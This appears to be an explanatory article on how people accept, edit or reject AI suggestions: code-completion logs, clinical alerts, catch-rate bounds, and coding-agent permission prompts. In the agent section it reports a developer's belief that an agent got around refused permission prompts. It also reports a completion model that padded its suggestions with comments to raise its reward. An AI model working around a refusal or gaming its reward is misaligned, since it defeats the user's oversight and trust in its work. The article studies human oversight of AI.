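# How professionals accept, edit and reject AI suggestions at work, and whether their review catches errors

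## What logs of AI suggestions record, and when a rejection counts as a check

Software now shows professionals lines of code, draft letters, drug warnings and marked-up scans. For example, an AI system may propose the next few lines when a programmer stops typing, or draft a reply before a doctor opens a patient's message. Each of these outputs is a suggestion, whether a language model or a simple rule produced it, and the professional can accept, edit or reject it. Employers and regulators rely on professionals to catch the software's mistakes when they make that decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act legally requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

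A common measure of these decisions is the acceptance rate, which is the number of accepted suggestions divided by the number shown. It is easy to collect because the software already logs the clicks. People can accept most suggestions without rubber-stamping them, or reject many without scrutiny, so the rate is not a reliable measure of care. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe error detection as identifying inadequate output and deciding whether to override it. They argue that its success depends on how detectable the errors are, how able the overseer is to spot them and how well the available interventions work. The acceptance rate measures none of these factors. Rejections work as a check only if people reject wrong suggestions more often than right ones, and establishing this requires finding out which suggestions were wrong.

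### From the screen to the finished work

*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) describes the log kept by the August 2022 version of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes code as programmers type. When the programmer pauses, Copilot displays a possible continuation in grey. It logs a row when the suggestion appears and another when the programmer accepts it, rejects it or browses to an alternative. Each row holds a time stamp and features of the suggestion and of the code that prompted it. Pressing Escape and typing something different both count as rejections, so a programmer who read the code, found a bug and refused it leaves the same kind of row as one who never looked at it.

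To learn what programmers do between logged events, Mozannar and colleagues gave 21 of them a short task with Copilot. Each then watched a recording of the session and labelled what they had been doing at every point. The programmers accepted 34% of the 1,024 suggestions Copilot showed, but the rate varied widely with what they were doing. It was 80% while they were examining the suggestion, 7% while they were writing new functionality, and 98% when they had decided to take the code now and verify it later, which the researchers call deferring thought. Programmers deferred thought to see the code with colour highlighting, or because Copilot was offering a function one line at a time and a single line made little sense alone.

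Accepting a suggestion doesn't always mean approving it, because programmers sometimes defer checking until after they accept. They went on to edit 53% of these deferred suggestions, compared with 18% of the accepted suggestions they had verified first. The time a suggestion spends on screen can also understate how long programmers take to check it. They accepted deferred suggestions after 3.25 seconds on average, but verification took 15.21 seconds when the researchers included the later checking. The exact percentages may not apply to other workplaces, because the study had only 21 participants, 11 of whom had never used Copilot before, and the researchers chose the tasks. The finding that programmers can accept a suggestion without having checked it seems more likely to hold elsewhere.

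A bigger log does not obviously help. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used the data from those 21 sessions to predict whether a programmer would accept a suggestion. The predictions were right 61.9% of the time with the telemetry alone, and 83.6% of the time with the programmers' own labels of what they were doing. Acceptance therefore depends a good deal on the person's state at that moment, which the telemetry leaves out. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) uses a much larger industrial log of 66,329 interactions, which stores the code context, developer characteristics and project environment with each decision, but none of those fields records whether the code was right.

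Two more measures apply after a professional accepts a suggestion. Modification is any change the professional then makes to it, and survival is the share of AI output still present in the final product. Mozannar and colleagues recommend counting the accepted suggestions that remain in the code after a set time, such as ten minutes, because programmers who accept suggestions before checking them inflate the plain acceptance rate. This is an improvement, but unnoticed errors also survive, and good code can be deleted when plans change.

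A suggestion log doesn't record checks made elsewhere. A programmer may run tests in another window, or a doctor may look something up in the patient's chart. The log also lacks the user's reasons unless the system prompts for them. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), therefore asks organisations to log each override of an AI decision and the reasons for it (*Human review*, part of its audit guidance).

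The acceptance rate also depends on how many suggestions count as shown. Software makers count these differently, and they can change the rate by showing fewer suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues estimated that Copilot could hide a quarter of its suggestions, 95% of which programmers would have rejected, and that this would raise the acceptance rate by 7.2% without programmers reading more carefully or the underlying model improving. When they used acceptance as the reward for choosing which suggestions to display, the method favoured fragments over complete pieces of code, and the quality of the suggestions fell.

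### Who has to act

Some suggestions have no effect until the person acts, such as a draft reply that the doctor must send. Others take effect, or block an action, unless the person acts against them. A pre-ticked laboratory order goes through unless the clinician unticks it, and a drug warning may hold up a prescription until the doctor overrides it. Dekker and Woods studied an extreme version of this second arrangement in air traffic control in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. Under proposed designs, aircraft would gain more autonomy over their flight paths and the controller would step in only for exceptions, which they call management by exception.

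Logs count an overlooked suggestion as a rejection if someone must act for it to take effect, and as an acceptance if it takes effect by default. So if doctors accept 80% of draft replies, they took some action on each of those drafts, but if they accept 80% of pre-ticked orders, some of them may never have noticed the box.

In *Effect of a Default Order vs an Alert*, Mehta, Torgersen and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of presenting the same suggestion at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. The suggestion was to test patients for hepatitis C if they were born between 1945 and 1965. At first, a pop-up asked clinicians to order or decline the test, and they ordered it for 42.4% of patients. Later, the test was pre-ticked in the set of orders that clinicians use at admission, so they had to opt out and state a reason to decline it. They then ordered it for 80.5% of patients. Acceptance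 nearly doubled even though the medical case for the test had not changed. The new design also saved clicks and fitted an existing routine, so the pre-ticked box alone may not explain the whole increase.

*Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* (Raban, Gates and colleagues, 2023) reviews a study in which a hospital pre-selected an order for clinicians and later removed the pre-selection. Clinicians ordered a platelet count after 7% of platelet transfusions when the order was optional and after 59.4% when it was pre-selected. When the hospital removed the pre-selection, the figure fell back to 7.5%.

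Even within one system, the amount of review can depend on what the machine suggests. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO describes a recruitment tool that scores job candidates red, amber or green. The manager's training says to review every score. In practice the manager studies the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes those red rejections as solely automated decisions, although a human clicked the button. (Turning down a red candidate means accepting the machine's suggestion, so a log that counted "rejections" without saying of what would get this case backwards.)

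### What a rejection rate can and cannot reveal

Four quantities are enough to set the problem out:

- e, the error rate, is the share of suggestions that are wrong before anyone reviews them.
- r, the rejection rate, is the share of all suggestions that reviewers reject. A suggestion that they correct counts as rejected here.
- c, the catch rate, is the share of wrong suggestions that reviewers reject or correct.
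- f, the false rejection rate, is the share of right suggestions that they reject.

Out of N suggestions, e·N are wrong, and reviewers reject c·e·N of those. The other (1 − e)·N are right, and reviewers reject f·(1 − e)·N of those. Adding the two and dividing by N gives

r = c·e + f·(1 − e)

A log supplies r. An audit of a sample may supply e, although a small e takes a lot of auditing: Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, notes that it takes about 3/x clean audits in a row to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below x, so about 300 for an error rate below 1%. Even then c and f are both unknown and there is only one equation. Rearranging it gives

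c = (r − f·(1 − e)) / e

The catch rate is highest when f = 0, so that every rejection hit an error, which makes c equal to r/e. It is lowest when f = 1, so that reviewers rejected every right suggestion and only the rejections left over fell on wrong ones. Since c is a share, it also has to lie between 0 and 1. Hence

max(0, (r − (1 − e))/e) ≤ c ≤ min(1, r/e)

Suppose that 5 of every 100 suggestions are wrong and reviewers reject 3. Even if all three rejected suggestions are wrong, the other two errors get through. Reviewers therefore catch at most 60% of the errors, and may catch none.

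If reviewers instead reject 70 of 100 suggestions, and the same 5% are wrong, the rejections could include all five wrong suggestions or none of them. The catch rate could therefore be anything from 0 to 100%. But the false rejection rate, the share of right suggestions that reviewers reject, must be between 68% and 74%.

The proportions are often reversed for alerts, because most of them may be irrelevant. If 90% of alerts are wrong and doctors override 90% of all alerts, they must catch at least 89% of the wrong ones. That catch rate looks excellent, but the harm to patients comes from overriding right alerts, and f, the share of right alerts overridden, could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

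| Error rate e | Rejection rate r | Catch rate c | False rejection rate f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 0 to 60% | 0 to 3% |
| 5% | 70% | 0 to 100% | 68 to 74% |
| 90% | 90% | 89 to 100% | 0 to 100% |

Acceptance rates alone therefore don't show whether review works. A very low rejection rate can show that review is failing, but only if someone has independently measured the error rate, e. This fits fairly well with the ICO's 2019 position, as reported in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), that monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Routine agreement alone is not enough to flag a reviewer, since someone reviewing a very accurate system should agree nearly always. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026)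 adds that a high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of desirable oversight either, and recommends reading such figures together with reviews of individual cases.

A catch rate well above the false rejection rate would show that review works. Someone who rejects 70% of suggestions at random has a catch rate (c) and a false rejection rate (f) of 70%, without having judged any of the suggestions. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates the two rates by calculating acceptance separately for correct and incorrect advice. It includes only cases where the person's own first decision differed from the AI's, which is sensible because people who would have made the same decision anyway have not relied on the AI.

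### Why errors get past reviewers

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a signal detection problem. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a person distinguishes wrong suggestions from right ones, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person requires before calling a suggestion wrong. A catch rate depends on both. A reviewer who starts requiring more evidence will catch fewer errors and reject fewer right suggestions, without becoming worse at telling them apart.

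Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. The standard definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes from Mosier and colleagues, covers both commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it. A log of suggestions can record only commission errors. If a program fails to mark a tumour on a scan, the radiologist has no suggestion to accept or reject, so the miss doesn't affect the acceptance rate.

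Alert fatigue, a decline in attention to warnings as their number grows, pushes people toward rejection instead. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) says it arises when a system generates many irrelevant alerts for a small number of useful ones. Raban and colleagues describe clinicians who routinely override alerts without considering whether they matter. Automation bias lowers c and fills the log with acceptances, while alert fatigue raises f and fills it with rejections, but in both cases hardly anyone has weighed the suggestion itself.

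Rarity is a separate difficulty, because people searching images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase, miss rare targets more often than common ones. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too.

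Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people wanted considerably more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change reliably. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. The true shift is probably less than 1.8, because the smaller studies reported the most extreme effects, a pattern publication bias would produce.

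It is less certain how far this applies to reading code or letters, but the same pattern appears in labelling data for AI systems, a task closer to office work. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), misses fell and false alarms rose as targets became more common, and in one experiment people missed more than half of the targets when these made up 10% of the items. However, Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every item whether they had been right. Much professional work offers no such feedback, and a translator, for example, may never hear about a missed mistake, so the effect could be weaker there than in the laboratory.

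*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies the finding to AI, arguing that more accurate systems make the remaining errors rarer and therefore easier to miss, so verifying them may take more effort. This argument has not been tested directly. On Wolfe's figures, searchers would miss 350 targets in 10,000 images if half the images contained targets, but 30 if only 1% did, even though they would catch a smaller share of the targets. Better suggestions can still leave more errors in total if people use many more of them. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency whose error rate halves while applications triple, so harmful approvals rise by half.

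Lijo reaches a related conclusion without assuming any lapse of attention. In its model, a worker keeps checking as long as it is worth the time, given the later consequences of errors. The share of all suggestions that are wrong and get through, e·(1 − c), stays constant as the AI improves, because the worker saves time by checking less. That share falls only once the AI is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. It stays exactly constant only under a particular assumption about how fast people find errors, and varies under others. Under any of these assumptions, workers who overtrust the AI finish sooner and let more errors through. Lijo tested that prediction on AI reviewers checking figures against company filings. When told that the drafting system made errors one-tenth as often as it actually did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of nine figures and let a wrong one through in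 22.5% of briefs, up from none. It is unknown whether people would respond as sharply.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people using coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands on their own to complete programming tasks. Some of the agent's work contained defects that produced no visible failure. Participants resolved 12 of 24 such defects when the task came directly after one in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are too small for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that suspicion fades quickly. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident that the work was fine, so asking reviewers how confident they are is a poor substitute for measuring how many errors they catch.

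### Four grades of evidence

Logs alone are the weakest evidence about whether review works. They provide the rejection rate and sometimes survival. Combined with an independent estimate of e, they also give the bounds above.

In some logs, experts have judged each decision. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* describes how this works for drug alerts. A group of physicians, pharmacists and nurses agrees on criteria for each type of alert, then checks the doctor's stated reason for the override against the patient's chart and the guidelines. For instance, "patient has already tolerated" the drug may be an acceptable reason to override a dose warning if the chart supports it. A panel that judges only the overrides can calculate the share of rejections that were justified, c·e/r, but not the catch rate, which requires judging the accepted suggestions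 as well. A doctor who overrides only one alert, correctly, scores 100% on the first measure no matter how many wrong ones they accept.

Seeded errors are known mistakes that researchers place among the suggestions. They don't require a panel because the right answer is settled in advance. Researchers can measure c directly from them, and can measure f from the untouched suggestions if those are known to be right. Seeded tests are not fully realistic, though, because researchers choose which mistakes to plant and usually plant more than would occur naturally, to keep the study from taking too long. If rare errors are harder to catch, a seeded test will tend to overestimate how often reviewers catch errors in normal work.

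Evidence on outcomes after overrides ranks highest. It compares what happened to the patient, the defendant or the software when the person overrode the machine with what happened when the person followed it. Gaube and colleagues define the effectiveness of oversight by the reduction in harm, and only this kind of evidence measures harm itself. This ranking is rough, since a good seeding study can be worth more than a careless comparison of outcomes. Each case reveals the result of only one choice, and professionals tend to override in unusual cases, which might have turned out differently from ordinary ones whatever anyone decided. A fair comparison therefore needs either random assignment or cases that closely resembled each other when the decision was made.

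## Which code completions programmers accept

Copilot's grey suggestions are an example of inline completion, in which a language model reads the code around the cursor and predicts what the programmer will type next, from a few words to several lines. Pressing Tab inserts the prediction. Programmers don't ask for these suggestions and lose little by ignoring them, so the editor can offer many. In most published logs, programmers turn down more than half of them.

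Google's engineers have accepted a growing share of code completions. *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (Tabachnyk and Nikolov, 2022) reported that they accepted 25% of single-line completions and 34% of longer ones. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) reported a rate of 37%. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reported 45% over four weeks in March 2025, when accepted AI-generated characters made up 28.7% of new code.

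### How Google counts

Google calculates its acceptance rate by dividing the accepted completions by the total accepted and rejected, and it counts a rejection only if the completion was visible for at least 750 milliseconds. The cutoff excludes completions that flash up while an engineer is typing quickly. If 100 completions appear, the engineer accepts 30, and 20 of the others vanish in under 750 milliseconds, Google's rate is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%, instead of 30%. Companies without such a cutoff will report lower rates for the same behaviour. Many of the rejections that Google does count may still be of code that nobody read, because 750 milliseconds is too short to read several lines.

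The definition has changed slightly over the years. In 2024 a completion counted as shown only if it was visible for more than 750 milliseconds while the engineer was not typing. The share of code written by AI depends even more on definitions. Google's 28.7% is the number of accepted AI characters divided by all the characters that engineers typed, pasted or accepted, excluding very large pastes. Excluding all pastes raises the figure for the same four weeks to 70.6%. The two percentages imply that engineers pasted about 59% of new characters, accepted 29% from the AI and typed 12%. The 50% that Google reported in 2024 also excluded pastes, so it should be compared with the 70.6%.

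| Period | Acceptance rate | Average characters per accepted completion | AI share of new code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, single-line | 25% | 21 | 2.6% |
| 2022, multi-line | 34% | 73 | 0.6% |
| 2024 | 37% | not given | 50% without pastes |
| March 2025 | 45% | 62 | 28.7% with pastes, 70.6% without |

Better models explain some of the rise, but Google also changed the system around the model. Engineers often typed faster than the model could respond, and its suggestions could change between keystrokes, for example from "Build" after one letter to "Bundle" after two. Acceptance rose by 17% when Google began reusing an earlier suggestion for as long as it matched what the engineer had typed. In a randomised experiment with more than 2,500 engineers in each group, giving the model more relevant code to work from raised acceptance by a further 5%.

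An older change is harder to interpret. In the programming language Go, about 8% of completions would not compile, meaning that the computer could not turn them into a working program. Google added a filter that removed 80% of these, or about 6% of all completions. Over the first six weeks, the acceptance rate for single-line completions grew 1.9-fold in the languages with a filter and 1.3-fold in those without one. Removing 6% of completions can raise the rate by only about 7%, even if engineers would have rejected them all, so if Go is typical, most of the difference had another cause. Tabachnyk and Nikolov presume that engineers came to trust the tool more, which would mean they were accepting kinds of completions they had previously rejected. The languages may also have differed in other ways, since Google did not assign the filter at random.

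### Edits that the engineer asked for

Google's engineers accept 68% of suggestions from a second feature, Transform Code. The engineer selects some code and types an instruction, such as "add tests", and the model proposes an edit. The instructions average 37 characters. An engineer who types an instruction wants a change at that spot and is waiting for it, which is seldom true of a completion. The gap between 68% and the 45% for completions therefore doesn't show that the edits contain better code.

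Google raised this rate partly by collecting corrections from engineers. Volunteers who rejected an edit could record the change they would have made themselves, and training the model on 400 of these corrections raised acceptance from 55% to 63%. The model had been making unrelated changes and deleting half-finished code, apparently because its earlier training examples were all finished, reviewed code. Some of those edits might have passed as improvements in a finished file, but the engineers were still writing the code.

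Google also tested whether engineers would review edits faster if the editor displayed them more clearly. The old display highlighted whole blocks, including unchanged lines, and showed a moved line as a deletion and an addition. The new display marked only the lines the model had edited and labelled moved lines as moved. Tabachnyk and colleagues randomly assigned engineers to one of the two displays. With the new display, review time fell by 7% and acceptance rose by 2.2%, or by 4.5% for larger edits.

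Both groups received edits from the same system, so the display must have caused the difference. The most natural explanation is that engineers could now recognize good edits they had previously given up on. But highlighting fewer lines could also make engineers less suspicious of bad edits. Google reports no measure of errors, so the experiment can't separate these two effects. A shorter review is an improvement only if engineers still catch the same share of errors.

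### Choosing which completions to show

Chandra and Tabachnyk observe that code authors increasingly become reviewers, and that Google typically balances the burden of reviewing against the benefit by setting targets for the acceptance rate. One way to reach such a target is to show fewer completions. The software estimates how likely the programmer is to accept a completion and hides it if that likelihood is below a threshold. Raising the threshold mostly hides completions the programmer would have rejected, so the acceptance rate goes up.

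By 2022, GitHub Copilot was withholding suggestions in some situations. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the programmer Parth Thakkar found a small statistical model inside Copilot. The model used 11 features to score each situation, including the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%.

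The three work on Cursor, a code editor built around AI, and they put the threshold into the training of the completion model itself. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it earns more of a numerical reward. In their simplified example the model earns 0.75 when the programmer accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the programmer rejects it, and gets 0 for showing nothing. If p is the probability of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

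0.75·p − 0.25·(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward will show a suggestion only when it estimates that p is above 25%. To set the threshold at any other value t, the reward for an acceptance would be 1 − t and the loss for a rejection would be t. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the option to jump elsewhere in the code.

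The method can train the model only on decisions about suggestions made by its current version, so Cursor releases new versions to its users throughout the day. Releasing each version and collecting the acceptances and rejections for the next round of training takes one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher accept rate.

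Multiplying these figures gives 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, so programmers accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before. If they had been accepting 300 out of 1,000, they would now accept about 303 out of 790, raising the rate from 30% to 38%. Sparing them about 200 useless interruptions is worthwhile, but the higher rate doesn't mean that they got more help from the tool or judged it differently.

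JetBrains, which makes programming editors, got a similar result when it tested a filter on its users. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system showed programmers only 31% of the completions it generated, and that they accepted 31% of those. Adding the filter raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language. The share of code that came from completions fell by 10 to 14%, although the groups were small and the fall could be due to chance.

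Hiding completions that programmers are likely to reject could raise the acceptance rate without any change to the model or the programmers. Mozannar and colleagues estimated the effect from the Copilot logs of 535 Microsoft programmers, who accepted 22.5% of completions in the test data. Their filter could hide 53% of the completions, 91% of which programmers would have rejected. They estimate that acceptance would then rise to 45.6%, but expect this figure to be too high. It does seem too high, because out of every 100 completions the filter would hide about 5 that programmers had accepted, leaving 18 accepted out of 47 shown, or 38%. Even this smaller rise would equal most of the increase in Google's acceptance rate between 2022 and 2025.

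### From accepted to retained characters

GitHub originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. In *The road to better completions*, GitHub explains that it changed its approach because this could wrongly favour large numbers of short and simple suggestions. The first line of a ten-line completion is more likely to be right than all ten lines together, so a tool can raise its acceptance rate by offering one line at a time.

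GitHub researchers Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues had warned in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) that cutting each suggestion in half would turn one acceptance into two without adding many rejections. Mozannar and colleagues measured how strongly their own acceptance-trained method favoured fragments. They used their model to score every possible stopping point in correct solutions to 164 programming problems. When the prompt included some code, a fragment from the first fifth of the solution scored highest in more than 60 of the problems. In at least 40, the first token alone (a single word or symbol) scored highest.

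GitHub now also optimises for accepted-and-retained characters, the amount of suggested text that programmers accept and keep in their code. It reports that its newer model produced 20% more retained characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate. Because the measure rewards longer completions, an early version learned to pad them with comments (notes that the computer ignores), and GitHub had to add a penalty for comments.

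Programmers change many of the completions they accept. Ziegler and colleagues studied 2,047 Copilot users, who accepted 27% of the completions they saw. On average, 64% of a user's accepted completions were unchanged after 30 seconds, and 46% after ten minutes. Most of the changes were small. After ten minutes, 76% of accepted completions were at least mostly intact, meaning that no more than about a third of the characters differed. Programmers had deleted or heavily rewritten the remaining quarter or so.

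The researchers also asked these users how productive Copilot made them feel. Acceptance rate correlated with the answers better than retention did, contrary to the researchers' expectations, but the correlation was only 0.24. The share of accepted completions that were unchanged after ten minutes did not correlate with perceived productivity. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a rough template to rework can help as much as a perfect but obvious line. An edit may therefore mean that the programmer is correcting a mistake or building on a useful start.

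### What predicts acceptance

Whether a completion is accepted seems to depend heavily on the programmer. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* covers 66,329 interactions from 113 developers on 12 projects at one technology company over six months. Accepted completions tended to come from developers and projects with a record of accepting more of them, to follow longer gaps between completions, and to appear in projects with less existing code before the cursor. Neither the completion's length nor its similarity to the preceding code made a clear difference. Accepted completions also tended to come from older versions of the editor. The company's explanation is that the libraries its developers used had changed, while the model was still trained on older code.

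A small neural network used this kind of information to predict, before a completion appeared, whether the developer would accept it. It was right 97.3% of the time, but always predicting rejection would have been right about 90% of the time, because developers accepted only about one in ten completions in the test data. On a test set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections, where guessing would score 50%, the network still reached 92.2%. The editor version contributed most to its accuracy, followed by the developer's past acceptance ratio.

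It's unclear whether decisions are this predictable elsewhere. Mozannar and colleagues' best model for the Microsoft logs could use the text of the completion, but it was right 81% of the time on programmers it had not seen before, and always predicting rejection would have been right about 78% of the time. The editor version was the network's strongest predictor, but it may partly reflect something else that varied between teams or months.

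The network had no access to the text of the completion, so much of the outcome must have depended on factors already in place before the developer saw any code. One possible reason is that some developers habitually press Tab to accept almost anything. But a careful developer who writes the kind of routine code the model gets right will also have a high past acceptance ratio and be easy to predict. The weight of past acceptance is therefore weak evidence of how closely developers check completions. Better evidence would be whether people who accept more completions also accept a larger share of the wrong ones, and whether that share exceeds what their general readiness to accept would produce.

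In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Applebaum and colleagues (2026) studied 55 students in a first-year programming course, not professionals. Their tool occasionally offered a completion with a seeded error as an attention check, such as a line that decreased a counter when the program needed to increase it. Students who accepted a larger share of completions with Tab tended to fail more of these checks (a correlation of 0.73). Part of this correlation is automatic, because anyone who accepts nearly everything will accept the seeded errors too. Students who left completions on screen for longer before acting tended to fail fewer checks, but the correlation was weak (−0.26) and could be chance in a group of 55. They did no better on the programming task. Time on screen doesn't seem to be a good substitute for measuring how many errors people catch.

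### Time spent checking and deleting

Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers record and label their coding sessions. The programmers spent 22.4% of the time verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new code. Verifying and editing suggestions together took about a third of the session. These figures are dated because they come from the August 2022 version of Copilot. Programmers with more than six years of professional experience accepted 30% of suggestions and the others accepted 38%, but the groups were too small to establish a difference.

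*Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on longer periods. It compares two years of editor logs from 400 regular users of JetBrains' AI assistant with logs from 400 people who never used it. From October 2022 to October 2024, the number of characters AI users typed per month rose by an average of 587 each month, and their monthly deletions rose by 102. For non-users, the increases were 75 and 7.6. AI users therefore made about 17 extra deletions for every 100 extra characters they typed, compared with about 10 for non-users.

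This would fit with programmers accepting code first and cleaning it up afterwards. But the logs don't record which suggestions people accepted, or whether the text they deleted was the AI's or their own. People whose workload was growing may also have been more likely to take up the assistant, and some of the "non-users" may have used another company's AI. Most of the 62 programmers in a separate survey had not noticed such a change. Half said they edited their code about as often as before, and 44% said more often.

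### What a rejected completion usually means

Most logs record all rejections the same way. De Moor and colleagues distinguish completions that a programmer explicitly cancels, by pressing Escape, clicking the mouse or moving the cursor, from those the programmer types past. They consider the cancellations more likely to be a sign of frustration. A cancellation doesn't show whether the code was wrong, since a correct completion in the wrong place is just as annoying.

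In the labelled Copilot sessions, programmers usually accepted a suggestion when they were actually examining it. They accepted only 12% of the suggestions that appeared while they were thinking about what to write next, and 11% of those that appeared while they were writing a comment or function name to tell Copilot what they wanted. Copilot interrupted them 234 times while they were writing these instructions, which accounts for about three in ten of all the rejections in the study. Those suggestions came before the programmers had finished asking, and 81% of their attempts to write an instruction still ended with an accepted suggestion. In one of the most common sequences in the recordings, a programmer writing new code saw a suggestion and kept typing without stopping to check it.

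Better models will not eliminate all of these rejections. As Jackson and colleagues note, even a model with perfect knowledge and reasoning would sometimes be unable to tell what the programmer was going to do next. Two correct ways of writing a function can differ in every line, and the programmer will reject the one they were not planning to write. Measures used for other kinds of review would count this as a false rejection, but it does no harm because the programmer then writes the code by hand. Some rejections do catch bugs, but the acceptance logs don't distinguish them from the many cases where the programmer simply had something else in mind.

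## How often people refuse a coding agent's permission prompts

A coding agent acts by itself, unlike a code completion, which does nothing until the programmer presses Tab. A single command from an agent can wipe a database or send a password to a stranger's server. Many agents therefore show the user a permission prompt with the command or file concerned before certain actions, and wait until the user allows or refuses the action.

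Most of the published figures concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*, manual mode prompts the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, but not before reading files inside the project. Refusing a prompt stops that action but not the task, and the agent may try another way to complete it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an interview with a developer who had refused several requests from a similar agent, OpenAI's Codex. After a while the requests stopped but the work continued, and the developer thought the agent had found a way around the refusals.

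### Switching the prompts off

Users can turn off prompts for particular commands by clicking "don't ask again" or writing a rule that always allows them. They can also choose a mode that allows all file edits, or start a session in bypass mode, which skips nearly all prompts and which Anthropic recommends only for isolated machines. Since August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, where an automated check, rather than the user, reviews actions. The figures below therefore mostly describe the system Anthropic was replacing.

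Many users had already opted out of some or all permission prompts by then. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a command. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule allowing some commands. Many of these rules were very broad. For instance, a rule that allows any Python command lets the agent run any program it has just written.

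The approval rate covers only actions that produced a prompt, so it leaves out everything that a rule or mode had already allowed. The people most tired of prompts have often turned them off. Those who kept them may be more careful than average, and the remaining prompts may be less routine.

### Commands and plans

Even so, users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Five months earlier, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported 93%. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, which could come from changes in the users, the agent's commands or how closely people read them.

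Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. Anthropic takes the higher rate as a sign that people scrutinise plans but approve commands by reflex. That may well be right, but there are other reasons users would reject plans more often.

One explanation is that users have opinions about plans, whereas few people have a preference about routine steps such as listing the files in a folder. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to attribute the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to either the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and about 20% of those about how to do it. Someone who rejects a plan may simply prefer a different one, much as programmers turn down correct completions that don't match what they had in mind.

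*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than the developer requested (51%). Only 34% said they had stepped in to stop a risky or destructive command. Reviewing the agent's plan is a good way to catch the first two problems, and sometimes the third.

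Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks plans and previews of file changes as the most informative ways for agents to present their requests. Most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, which is the least informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it approves whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 incident reports analysed in that paper, 31 involved approval prompts that gave the user too little information, and 80 involved users who had switched on automatic approval.

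Commands also outnumber plans, because each user instruction sets off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred, while one plan covers many actions. Rejecting a plan disrupts little because the work has not started, but refusing a command holds up a task already under way. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that having to click something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

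The two rejection rates don't show which explanation is right, because nobody has measured how many of the plans or commands were wrong. If 40% of plans missed what the user wanted but only one command in a thousand was dangerous, people who reviewed both with equal care would still reject far more plans than commands.

Wu and colleagues provide better evidence that commands get less care than code, because they asked the same developers about both kinds of review. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who inspected line-by-line file changes were somewhat more careful about four types of action, including destructive commands and reading passwords. These are self-reports, but people have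 little reason to exaggerate how carelessly they approve actions.

### What a 97% approval rate leaves open

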